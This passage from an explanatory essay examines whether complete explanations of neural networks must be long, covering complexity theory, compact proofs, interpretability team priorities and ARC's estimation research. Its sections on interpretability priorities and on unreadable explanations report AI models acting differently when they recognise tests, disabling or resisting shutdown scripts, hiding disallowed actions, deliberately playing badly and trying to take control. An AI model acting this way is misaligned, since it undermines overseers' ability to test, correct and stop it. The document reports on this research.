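These explanations become informative if the recipient knows that the model is simple in a suitable sense. For example, gradients are informative about functions with low slopes and little curvature, and SHAP and anchors are informative about shallow decision trees. A developer could also certify that an explanation holds for all inputs near the applicant's data, not just at one point. Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods can satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act without such additions.

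These theorems limit one easy way around the length argument, which is to replace one long explanation with many short ones, each for a single decision. People learn little about a model from the short explanations unless they already know that the model is simple or how widely each explanation applies. The theorems don't concern the length of complete explanations, and they don't cover mechanistic interpretability, which can examine the computation inside a network.

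### Complexity that comes from computation

All the lower bounds based on Kolmogorov complexity ignore how long a program takes to run. For example, AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so a short program could repeat its training and then calculate the probability of each move in any position. That program meets Suzuki and Wang's definition of a completely faithful explanation, which sets no time limit, even though running it would take as much computation as the original training.

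The inequality is consistent with this. K(y|x) is small even for a list of a million positions and their best moves, because a short program could find the best moves by exhaustive search. The environment therefore counts as simple, even if AlphaZero appears complex to people and computers with limited time.

The same trick doesn't work for a language model. A program that repeated its training would need the training text, which contains the facts. The proofs therefore support the length argument for networks that have learned about the world, but give it little support for networks that have only derived the consequences of simple rules. Many networks probably do both. Suzuki and Wang name limits on computing time as a subject for future work.

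Sophistication, one of several refinements of Kolmogorov complexity, separates the pattern in an object from its arbitrary details. A two-part description consists of a model that captures the object's regularities and the remaining details that pick out this particular object. Sophistication is the length of the shortest model among the two-part descriptions whose total length is close to the minimum. A record of coin tosses has high complexity but almost no sophistication, since the model is just "a string of this length" and everything else is detail. For the list of the capitals network's answers, the model can be "the comparisons that follow from some ranking of 200 capitals", and the details are the ranking itself. The sophistication is then about 200 bits, the length of the model, while the complete description takes about 1,445 bits.

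Sophistication doesn't solve the problem of AlphaZero, though. The model is only one part of a description that is about K(x) bits long, so sophistication can't be much larger than K(x), which is already small.

The time-bounded complexity of x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. If t is much shorter than AlphaZero's training, the short program that repeats the training is too slow, and the shortest program that is fast enough may have to contain a large part of what the network learned. Suzuki and Wang's derivation can be adapted to this measure when there are few possible outputs, as with the moves in a board game. If a reader can use an explanation quickly, the decoding program is quick too, because it only has to calculate a few hundred probabilities. Such an explanation therefore has to be about as long as the time-bounded complexity of good play, apart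 from the loss and the small terms. Instruction books have not reduced good Go play to a short list of rules, which suggests that this complexity is large but doesn't prove it.

A limit on running time doesn't account for how hard a short program is to find. A pseudorandom generator is a program that quickly stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a long string that looks random. The generator and the seed together form a short, fast program for the long string. But someone who sees only the long string can't find the seed in any reasonable time, or predict the next bit any better than a coin toss.

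Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure for observers with limited computing power. Classical theories of information imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, a conclusion they argue "is clearly missing the mark". Like sophistication, their measure splits a description into a model and the remaining details, but it considers only models that run within a fixed amount of computation. The chosen model M minimises L(M) + L(D|M), the length of the model plus the length of the remaining details, which is the same sum that Queloz and Beckmann use for compression. The first length is the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and the second is its time-bounded entropy, which measures the part that looks random to this observer.

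The split between time-bounded entropy and epiplexity depends on the structure that an observer can use. A file of random passwords has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because there is nothing in it to learn. Very repetitive code is low in both. Photographs of animals have high epiplexity because they have a lot of structure, but shuffling their pixels turns them into noise. The output of a pseudorandom generator counts as noise for anyone without the seed.

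By this measure, computation can create information. In Conway's Game of Life, a short rule determines which squares on a grid are on or off at each step. An observer with unlimited computing power needs only the rule, but one with less power does better by learning about the shapes that emerge, such as gliders, which move steadily across the grid, and how they interact. The weaker observer's model can therefore contain more structure than the program that generated the data. AlphaZero's knowledge of strategy similarly substitutes for a search that no computer could finish.

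Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the way a network's loss falls during training. They get a rough estimate by adding up how much the loss at each step exceeds the final loss. If a version of the capitals network started with a loss of 1 bit per answer, and the loss fell steadily to zero over 4,000 questions, the estimate would be 2,000 bits. For a more rigorous estimate, they train a second network to imitate the first and add up the differences between the two networks' predictions.

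Epiplexity fits trained networks better than Kolmogorov complexity does, because it counts both what a network learns from the world and what it works out by computation. For the same reason, it doesn't separate learned facts from machinery. The capitals network lowers its loss partly by learning to compare latitudes and partly by learning where the capitals are, and the epiplexity estimated from its training includes both.

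## Explaining learning, general principles or selected behaviours instead

The proofs apply only to complete explanations. Many researchers think these are out of reach or not worth the effort, and try to explain something smaller.

### How a network learns

Lillicrap and Kording propose explaining the process that produces a network rather than its finished weights. They point out that the papers on AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, and AlexNet, an early image recogniser, already do this. These papers name the task and the data source, then give short equations and recipes for the architecture (how the parts connect), the loss function (what counts as an error) and the learning rule (how errors change the weights). The equations and recipes can be short because they don't restate the facts in the data.

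Anyone who knows the recipe can change it and train a network for a different task, while someone who has only the finished weights can do little beyond the original task. Knowing the recipe also helps when training goes wrong. If the weight adjustments shrink to almost nothing in some layers, those layers stop learning, and an engineer can change the architecture or the size of the adjustments. Lillicrap and Kording concede that such diagnoses don't explain how the finished network computes.

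Sometimes the recipe narrows down what a network can have learned. Suppose a version of the capitals network has room for only 5,000 bits. It can't hold a separate answer for each of 19,900 pairs, so if it answers every question correctly, it must use a more compact method. We can't tell from the recipe whether that method is comparing latitudes or something else.

Lillicrap and Kording recommend the same approach for neuroscience. The connections between brain cells probably depend on what the animal has experienced, so they would rather ask what objective and learning rule could have produced the cells' responses. They hope the innate part is compact, because human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits and much of it is redundant. That limit is too loose to show that the rules are short, since reading 6 billion bits nonstop at the speed Suzuki and Wang assume would take a year and a half.

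The proposal's weakness is that one recipe can produce many networks. Running the same code on texts from 1996 and on texts from 1998 would produce two networks that give different answers for the capital of Kazakhstan. Adding the training data to the explanation makes it long again, and running the recipe only returns the weights, as with AlphaZero. So a developer can't tell from the recipe whether a particular network has a hidden flaw.

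Lillicrap and Kording accept this drawback because they think communicating a working model of something like image recognition is presumably hopeless. But they hope people can understand how learning turns data into computation. A good theory of that would let a developer predict what kind of method a network will learn from a given kind of data, though not every fact it will learn.

### How a language model can talk at all

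Researchers in the ambitious camp debate how to balance an explanation's completeness against its length. Bushnaq calls this debate premature in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of short online posts. Bushnaq doesn't understand how OpenAI's GPT-4 can talk, just as a 17th-century scholar wouldn't understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. The scholar would need a basic understanding of combustion engines before a blueprint of every plate and cable became useful.

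In a petrol engine, a spark ignites fuel in a closed cylinder, the hot gas expands and pushes a piston, and a crank converts this motion into rotation. This explanation applies to almost every petrol car but leaves out nearly everything about the Corolla. For language models, Bushnaq would like "a sketch of Python code" that could talk and that a person could write without training a network.

This resembles the intermediate language that Lillicrap and Kording describe, but it is a more modest goal because the program needn't produce text as well as GPT-4 does. Suzuki and Wang's inequality allows a short program that performs badly, so a program of a few pages that produces clumsy text would be consistent with the length argument.

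Jason Gross, who works on formal proofs about networks, asked in reply what the scholar lacks. If the scholar knows how a spark plug makes a spark and that petrol ignites and expands, a frame-by-frame description of the moving car would eventually convince the scholar that it can move. The only remaining difficulty would be for one person to hold the whole description in mind. Gross argues that people already have the corresponding building blocks for networks, the arithmetic operations. The remaining work is to compress a very long execution trace, and Gross measures an explanation against that trace, not against the weights.

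Gross is right that no single step in a network is mysterious. But a scholar who followed every frame might believe that the car moves without knowing that it needs its cylinders but not its seats. Bushnaq wants to know which few facts in the record produce the result. Compression could find these facts, but it doesn't always, as the shrunken ImageNet networks show.

Principles of this kind may not exist for language models. One commenter replying to Bushnaq guesses that any short account would be disappointing, and that an illuminating one, if it exists, might be tremendously complex. Another commenter would settle for principles good enough to build a machine that talks in a made-up toy language, because GPT-4's full ability seems to have too much structure for anyone to build from first principles.

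Several commenters propose a test on the TinyStories models, small networks that learned English from simple children's stories. The smallest one discussed has a single layer and 21 million weights. It writes grammatical sentences but incoherent stories. In one, a girl out for a walk is suddenly flying for no reason. A two-layer model tells a nearly coherent story about a bear and a bird. One commenter suspects that the one-layer model mostly stores which words tend to follow short sequences of other words, and doubts that understanding it would help much with GPT-4. Another expects that a program converting a TinyStories model into readable code would produce tens to hundreds of megabytes. At 8 bits per weight, the one-layer model takes up only 21 megabytes, so the code could be longer than the weights. These are guesses, but they suggest that even a tiny model may not reduce to a short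 Python program.

General principles are also of little help in understanding an individual case. For example, knowing the 200-bit rule doesn't help anyone find a wrongly stored capital. Similarly, someone who understands combustion engines can't tell whether a particular Corolla's brakes work. Bushnaq could answer that a mechanic who has never heard of an engine won't find the fault in a blueprint either. In the post, Bushnaq asks for principles first and leaves open how much detail people will need afterwards.

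### Behaviours that matter in use

Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the behaviour that matters for a network's use, but they don't say how to decide which behaviour that is. This works best for behaviours that a developer can name in a sentence, since an irregular selection takes many bits to state. They also want governments and companies to write AI rules that assume explanations will always be incomplete.

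In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team instead chooses an intermediate goal that would make advanced AI safer, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. It then picks a "proxy task" on a current model to measure progress, and tries the simplest methods first.

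Their main example comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour (acting against its developers' intentions) unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern in the model's internal numbers that accompanied this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern during the tests, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8 per cent. They could partly repair the test despite having a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. Nanda and colleagues note that subtracting the pattern might itself have caused the bad behaviour, if the pattern included concepts related to misalignment, but they doubt this.

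In another case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that its instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They didn't need to look inside the network. The explanation may not apply to other models, since the research group Palisade found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction.

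DeepMind's team also changed course because it was disappointed with sparse autoencoders, which it had spent much of 2024 working on. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Researchers often judge one by loss recovery, and Bushnaq explains in another post why the scores are misleading. In an example from the replies, the original model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 with the autoencoder and to 13 when everything at that point in the network is removed. The autoencoder recovers 91 per cent of the loss, but a model with a loss of 3 is far worse than one with a loss of 2. Bushnaq estimates that the best published autoencoder for GPT-4 left it performing like a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Nanda and colleagues see no sign that such errors are going away. On Sonnet 4.5, sparse autoencoders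 did no better than the pattern from one pair of prompts.

Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind suspect that networks contain some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Lillicrap and Kording expect the rules of good Go play to divide in the same way. Nanda's team is content to explain the legible part and either ignore the tail or put an upper limit on how much it can matter. They acknowledge that, strictly speaking, this gives up on complete reverse-engineering, but they think that making AI safe doesn't require it.

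A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact, but over the past year it has moved towards work that can help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives several reasons besides the difficulty of a complete account. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read that reasoning may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much more than earlier Claude models. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to find out why. The team now builds monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Some use tools that translate this activity into text, but Lindsey doesn't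 consider such tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

These decisions are only weak evidence for the length argument. Nanda and colleagues cite approximation errors and "self-repair", in which other parts of a network compensate when an experimenter removes one, making it hard to tell what the removed part did. Better methods might overcome these obstacles even if a complete explanation had to be long. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Both teams have concluded that partial explanations are worth more for now, which could be true even if a complete one were possible.

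### The behaviours nobody chose

An explanation of selected behaviours can miss whatever its makers didn't think of. If researchers explained only how the capitals network compares 45 European capitals, they would cover 990 of the 19,900 pairs, or 5 per cent, and would not notice a wrong latitude for Nairobi. Ordinary testing can also miss failures. If a model fails disastrously in one conversation in a million, a test of 100,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the failure. ARC therefore wants to use the network's structure to estimate how often such failures occur, without having to observe one.

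One of the original reasons for mechanistic interpretability was to discover unexpected behaviour. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early paper in the field, which notes that people still discover problematic abilities in large models years after training. Proxy tasks can also give false confidence. Nanda and colleagues themselves describe a lie detector that only recognises explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test made of such cases but miss strategic deception.

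*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the search for full understanding. It compares partial methods to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works. Because nobody knows why such a fix works, nobody knows when it will fail. As evidence of progress, the post cites circuits with only half a dozen components. A 2022 circuit for a behaviour of roughly similar complexity had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. The simpler circuits come from models that the researchers specially trained to have few connections, so it is unclear how far the method works on existing models.

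Supporters of selective explanation have two good replies. First, some of their tools can find things nobody was looking for. For example, sparse autoencoders revealed internal signals in language models that indicate whether the model can recall facts about a person or thing. Second, an investigator who starts from an incident doesn't have to foresee it, although the explanation then comes too late to prevent the first case.

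A commenter on the OpenAI researcher's post goes further and doubts that full understanding is possible. The commenter argues that reality is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no person can hold all of it in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't help, in the commenter's view, because being certain of an answer requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that would overturn it.

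How much an explanation can leave out depends on the question. To find out why the capitals network placed Oslo north of Rome, a researcher can follow the computation on that one input and ignore Nairobi's latitude. A question such as "Does this model ever conceal what it is doing?" covers every possible input, so a researcher can leave out a detail only after showing that it doesn't affect the answer.

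## Comparing an explanation with the computation instead of the weights

Other researchers still want to explain everything a network does and accept that the explanation will be long. They argue that people should compare its length with the network's computation instead of its weights.

Gross argued in the exchange with Bushnaq that an explanation's length should be compared with the execution trace of the network on all its training data, which is far longer than the list of weights. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for every token it reads, so if its training data contains a trillion tokens, the trace has about two trillion operations for each weight. An explanation with as many numbers as the network has weights would still be about two trillion times shorter than the trace.

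In the capitals network, the rule and the ranking are together about 28 times shorter than the list of answers (1,445 bits against 39,800). With 2,000 cities, they are 208 times shorter. The full trace is longer than the list, because it also includes the steps leading to each answer. As this network learns more, its explanation gets longer but becomes a smaller fraction of the length of the computation.

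Gross distinguishes compressing a program from compressing an explanation. The weights determine the whole trace, but people who have only the weights must still go through all of it, because they have to run the network on every input to find out what it does. An explanation is shorter, in this sense, only if it lets them skip some of those steps.

Suppose someone wants to show that the capitals network is always right. If the network stores latitudes, they can check the 200 latitudes against an atlas and show once that the comparing step works for any two numbers, but if it stores a table of answers, they have to check 39,800 entries. The rule and the ranking predict both networks' answers equally well, but the networks differ in how many steps the check takes.

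### Proofs of different lengths

Gross's view grew out of an experiment with formal proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with 8,320 weights, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers answer correctly on 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The researchers then proved a lower bound on each transformer's accuracy.

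Each proof has two parts. The first is a calculation that produces a number from the weights. The second is a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

A trivial proof shows, without any calculation, that the accuracy is at least 0 per cent. A brute-force proof runs the network on every input and gives the exact accuracy. To find proofs in between, the researchers had to work out how the networks do the task. The networks attend mostly to the largest number, because each number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one smaller. They then copy the number they attend to into their output. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

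| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 per cent | none |
| Uses the whole account of how the network works | 70.2 per cent | about 2 million |
| Checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3 per cent | about 34 million |
| Brute force | 99.9 per cent | about 140 trillion |

The proof that guarantees 95.3 per cent uses only part of this account. Gross and colleagues show that if a transformer this simple is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the more varied inputs made from the same numbers, which leaves far fewer cases to check. The shorter proof in the table also uses the steady rise in attention to treat all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for them.

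The 95.3 per cent proof saves almost all of the computation. It is about four million times shorter than brute force and gives up less than five percentage points. It looks hopelessly long compared with the network's weights, because it has about 4,000 operations for every weight.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs tended to use more understanding of the network. They measured understanding by how few free parameters someone would still have to fill in to describe the network's behaviour fully. Brute force leaves about a billion, the 95.3 per cent proof about 16,000, and the 70.2 per cent proof about 8,000. Some proofs rely on a simplified account of attention. When these proofs were of similar length, they guaranteed more for networks that the account fitted more closely.

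*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes using compact proofs to grade mechanistic explanations that researchers have found by other methods. A tight guarantee indicates that the explanation is accurate, and a calculation that takes little compute indicates that it is simple.

The experiment supports Gross's claim that understanding can shorten a computation, but only for one-layer networks and a task that involves no facts about the world. The researchers could not find a way to verify the copying step with little computation, apparently in part because they didn't understand how the weights carry it out. They also say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights into the networks.

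### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees, partly because a simplified account of a network never fits exactly, and a proof has to allow for the worst way the small errors could combine. For example, the networks calculate attention by multiplying four matrices (grids of numbers). Gross and colleagues can approximate the product with only a small error. But when they approximate each matrix separately and assume the worst case, the bound on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guarantees almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

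The Alignment Research Center (ARC) helped fund this work but thinks that proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. In ARC's 2024 post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, Jacob Hilton argues that proof is too strict a standard because it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the decimal digits of pi to be zeros, since nothing seems to favour one digit over another, but nobody has proved it.

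In a heuristic explanation, we instead assume by default that there is no structure beyond what we have found, make a best guess on that basis, and revise it if we find more. For example, we treat the digits of pi as random and give each possible digit a probability of one tenth. Interpretability researchers already reason this way informally. If they find a connection through which one curve-detecting unit in an image network strengthens another, they assume it matters, even though they haven't ruled out a third unit that cancels its effect.

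ARC also produced a heuristic explanation of the networks that pick the largest of four numbers. It follows roughly the same steps as the 95.3 per cent proof, but it estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst case, and its figures are much closer to the true accuracy. However, the estimate comes with no guarantee, and it can be badly wrong if the network contains structure that nobody has pointed out.

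### Counting surprise

Heuristic explanations aren't proofs, so ARC judges their quality by surprise accounting, which adds two quantities in bits. The first is the surprise of the explanation itself, meaning how many things about the network had to turn out a particular way for the explanation to hold. The second is how surprising the network's behaviour remains to someone who has the explanation. A lower total means a better explanation. Queloz and Beckmann use a similar sum for compression, with a model and a remainder.

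Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, so there are 256 possible input combinations. Two halves of the circuit read the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations, even though its gates look random.

1. Without an explanation, each output could equally well have been TRUE or FALSE. That makes 1 bit of surprise for each combination, or 256 bits.
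2. The final gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE for three of the four possible pairs of inputs. Pointing this out costs 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND gate. Each TRUE output then has a probability of 0.75, which leaves 256 × log2(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits. The total is about 107.25.
3. The NOT gates follow a pattern. Where the halves read the inputs, one half has a NOT gate wherever the other has none, and in later layers their NOT gates match. There are 15 such pairs of positions, so the pattern costs 15 bits, plus the 1 bit for the OR gate. It makes the halves tend to disagree. If the AND and OR gates are random, the correlation between the halves goes from −1 at the inputs to −0.125 at the final gate. The probability of TRUE rises to 0.78125, which leaves about 91.17 bits. The total is about 107.17.
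4. Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. There are seven such pairs, which adds 7 bits and brings the cost of the explanation to 23. By the laws of logic, one half is now the exact negation of the other. "A or not A" is always true, so no surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

The pattern of NOT gates hardly lowers the total at first, because describing it adds almost as much as it removes. It becomes useful only in combination with the pattern of AND and OR gates. Someone who rejected every finding that didn't shorten the explanation much could miss the complete explanation.

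The 256 outputs also have a much shorter description, "always TRUE", but it only restates what the circuit does. The 23 bits explain why these particular gates do it. Hilton built the circuit by choosing one half at random and negating it, so there is no more structure to find, barring a fluke.

These bit counts depend on assumptions, however. The OR gate counts as 1 bit only if AND and OR gates were equally likely beforehand, and in 2024 ARC had no general rule for choosing such assumptions.

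Hilton also considers a network that has memorised facts. A lookup table may not be the best explanation of its behaviour, because an explanation that uses how the network generalises may have lower total surprise. But if no explanation does better, Hilton counts the lookup table as good enough.

The ranking in the capitals network is a kind of lookup table, but if real latitudes follow no pattern, nothing shorter can replace it. The 1,445-bit explanation is then as good as possible by Hilton's standard. Hilton can agree with the length argument that an explanation must contain the learned facts, without treating the explanation's length as a defect.

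### What full understanding would take

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks for testing ambitious interpretability, uses surprise accounting to define full understanding. Someone fully understands a network's performance if the total surprise of their explanation is no greater than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. That number is at most the number of bits in the weights, so the weights limit how much surprise a full explanation can contain. The trace is still the baseline for measuring how much work the explanation saves.

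ARC studied three networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

- The smallest has 10 weights, handles two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC's researchers divided the possible inputs into a few regions in which the network behaves simply, and checked each region. Their explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits, which is plausibly what training had to supply.
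- A network with 32 weights handles three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy. ARC believes that it understands this one more or less fully.
- A network with 432 weights handles ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. Its researchers worked out what several of its units calculate, such as the largest number so far, but they couldn't turn this into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

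Checking every region doesn't work for the largest of these networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps in the computation. The surprise of such an explanation would soon far exceed the number of bits in the weights.

These networks contain no facts about geography or presidents, so learned facts can't be what makes them hard to explain. In practice, interpretability researchers struggle to explain a network's machinery long before the amount of space its facts take up becomes a problem.

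### An explanation as large as the network

The Alignment Research Center wants a computer to find explanations automatically. In 2022, its *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* described the hope that an explanation never needs more parameters (weights) than the model. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion parameters, so an explanation of why "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together in its output might need at most 175 billion too. Nobody could read an explanation that long, but a computer could search for it during training, which is itself a search for the model's parameters. If both searches were random, finding the explanation would take no longer than finding the model.

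The same post gives Conway's Game of Life as a counterexample. The rules of the game take perhaps 200 bits, but the explanation for some regularity on the grid might be the behaviour of a particular pattern of 250 cells. Writing down which cells are on takes 250 bits, and other patterns could be larger still, so there is no fixed limit on how much longer an explanation can be than the program it explains.

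ARC's answer was to compare the explanation with the computation. A pattern can cause a noticeable regularity only if it turns up often enough when the game runs on a large random grid. Someone who searches for patterns for as much computing time as it takes to simulate the grid should therefore find it. The limit now applies to the computation needed to find an explanation, and it depends on how much computation it takes to find and run the model. ARC presented this as a plausible conjecture, without proof.

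The Alignment Research Center (ARC) states this goal more exactly in *Competing with sampling* (2025). The usual way to estimate a network's average output is sampling, which means running the network on N random inputs and averaging the results. The squared error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In its "matching sampling principle", ARC conjectures that every kind of network has an estimator that, when given a suitable explanation, does at least as well as sampling in about the same time. The explanation can be no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of the weights.

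The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must derive its estimate from the network's structure, without assuming that the network's outputs on untested inputs resemble those on tested ones. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. A sampling estimate of the average would be 1. A mechanistic estimate would use 1 for those 100 inputs and 0 for all the others, until the explanation gives a reason to expect something else.

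An explanation could state the average without describing the computation behind it. ARC prevents this by requiring the estimator to do well on randomly chosen questions about the network, since a short explanation can't contain all the answers.

By 2026, Christiano wrote the estimator as G_m(X|π), where X is the quantity to estimate, π is the explanation and m is the computing budget. If X is random, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes a single π with roughly a trillion parameters will let the estimator answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need about n more bits of explanation.

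This arrangement means π only has to describe the structure in the network's behaviour, while the estimator uses computing time to work out the details that have no structure. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits, of which only the first ten matter. The circuit outputs 1 for 49 per cent of the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits. The explanation includes the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, but not the 49 per cent figure, which arises by chance. The estimator finds that figure by trying the 1,024 cases, or as many of them as its computing time allows.

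ARC doesn't expect to find π by inspecting a finished network. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network this way, nobody could recover its structure from the weights. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. If watching and recording took as much computing time as training, they would double the cost of producing a model.

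### Results on random networks

So far, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has mainly built estimators for networks with random weights. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes an algorithm that estimates a network's average output without running the network. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates summary statistics for each layer in turn, such as the average values of its neurons and the correlations between them.

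In theory, for a network of fixed depth and width n, the algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor of n at the same accuracy. In ARC's tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the algorithm sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations as sampling. It often took longer to run, though, because the researchers had not seriously tried to optimise it for the hardware.

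The advantage is greater for rare events. Sampling N inputs gives almost no information about an event much rarer than one in N. With a similar number of operations, the algorithm from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times lower than one in N to within 30 per cent. In June, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) invited the public to improve on these algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes estimators that compete with sampling on other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random logic formulas.

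None of these problems needs an explanation, because random weights contain no learned structure. The results are evidence that G_m can work when π is empty, but they don't show how long π must be for a trained network. ARC compares these results to the base case of a proof by induction, in which the later steps would update the explanation each time training changes the weights. As of June 2026, ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial example of learned structure.

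A promising attempt to fully formalize the matching sampling principle, which requires an estimator to match sampling but not to beat it, has failed. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by at least a small margin. If this were true, AI systems could search for estimators that beat sampling, without needing a definition of "mechanistic". After about six months of work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. Hilton and colleagues say this makes them only slightly less confident in the principle.

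### How likely the plan is to work

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, says the plan depends on two bets. One is that everything a computation does has a good explanation that people can find if they look hard enough. He thinks this is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising pattern they have found.

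The other assumption is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Christiano puts the chance of this at less than 50 per cent. The history of mathematics gives the assumption some support, since people have found and explained thousands of patterns by hand. But training finds far more complicated patterns, and nobody knows whether a computer can find explanations for them as efficiently.

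Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 put the chance of success at about zero, because the plan was so ambitious and so little of it existed. ARC has since made its goals more concrete and produced the results on random networks. But Christiano acknowledges that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard, and says explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone.

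### What an unreadable explanation is for

If π has a trillion parameters, nobody will read it. ARC expects the explanation to be as incomprehensible to people as the network is, and wants an algorithm to use it on their behalf. Hilton has called this approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

The main use would be to estimate how often a model does something catastrophic. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is one in 10^18. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but sampling each condition separately would take about three million in total. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate, even if the catastrophe had never occurred in a test. ARC has shown on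 a small scale that training on mechanistic estimates is possible, though it didn't work better than ordinary training.

The discussion below *Returning to ARC* considers a program that plays chess. ARC expects that, with a good explanation, predicting how often the program wins from a given position would take less computation than playing out the games. The explanation should also help find positions that break the assumptions that the program's play depends on, but it wouldn't teach anyone the rules of chess.

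The explanation would also never contain the sentence "the program isn't trying to win". But if the program deliberately played badly in some games, the explanation would include the mechanism responsible, so the estimated chance of winning would be lower in those games. Similarly, someone could estimate the chance that an investigation of an incident would find something badly wrong. ARC expects this estimate to jump when a model starts trying to take control.

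These uses are a good answer to the claim that an unreadable explanation is worthless, but a weaker one to premise 4 of the length argument, that understanding needs a compact description. The people who receive the estimates don't gain much understanding, and Queloz and Beckmann would presumably call this another case of opaque understanding. The weights are also a complete and unreadable explanation, and anyone can already use them by running the network. So an unreadable π is worth having only if it gives better answers than running the network, or gives them with less computation.

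For common events, anyone can test this by comparing the estimates with samples. For very rare events, which matter most to ARC, this comparison is impossible, so people would have to trust the algorithm that built π during training. They would also have to estimate the probability of the right event. For example, if they estimated the chance that an investigation would find something wrong, the estimate would stay low even if a model took control in a way that no investigation would reveal.

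## Explaining the machinery with the learned facts taken as given

The trillion-parameter explanation that ARC hopes for would be far too long for anyone to read. A relative explanation is shorter because it takes the learned facts as given and describes only how the network uses them. For the capitals network, the relative explanation is the 200-bit rule, "look up both latitudes and compare", with the ranking supplied separately.

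### Splitting the length in two

Let B be a network's behaviour on a stated set of inputs, and let F be a set of facts. One program can write out F, and a second can turn F into B. Together they produce B, so

K(B) ≤ K(F) + K(B|F) + c,

where c is a constant that covers the code joining the two programs. The length of a complete explanation includes both K(F) and K(B|F). The length of a relative explanation includes only K(B|F), the conditional complexity of the behaviour given the facts. In the capitals network, K(F) is about 1,245 bits and K(B|F) about 200.

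This is consistent with the proofs that complete explanations must be long. Rearranging the inequality gives

K(B|F) ≥ K(B) − K(F) − c,

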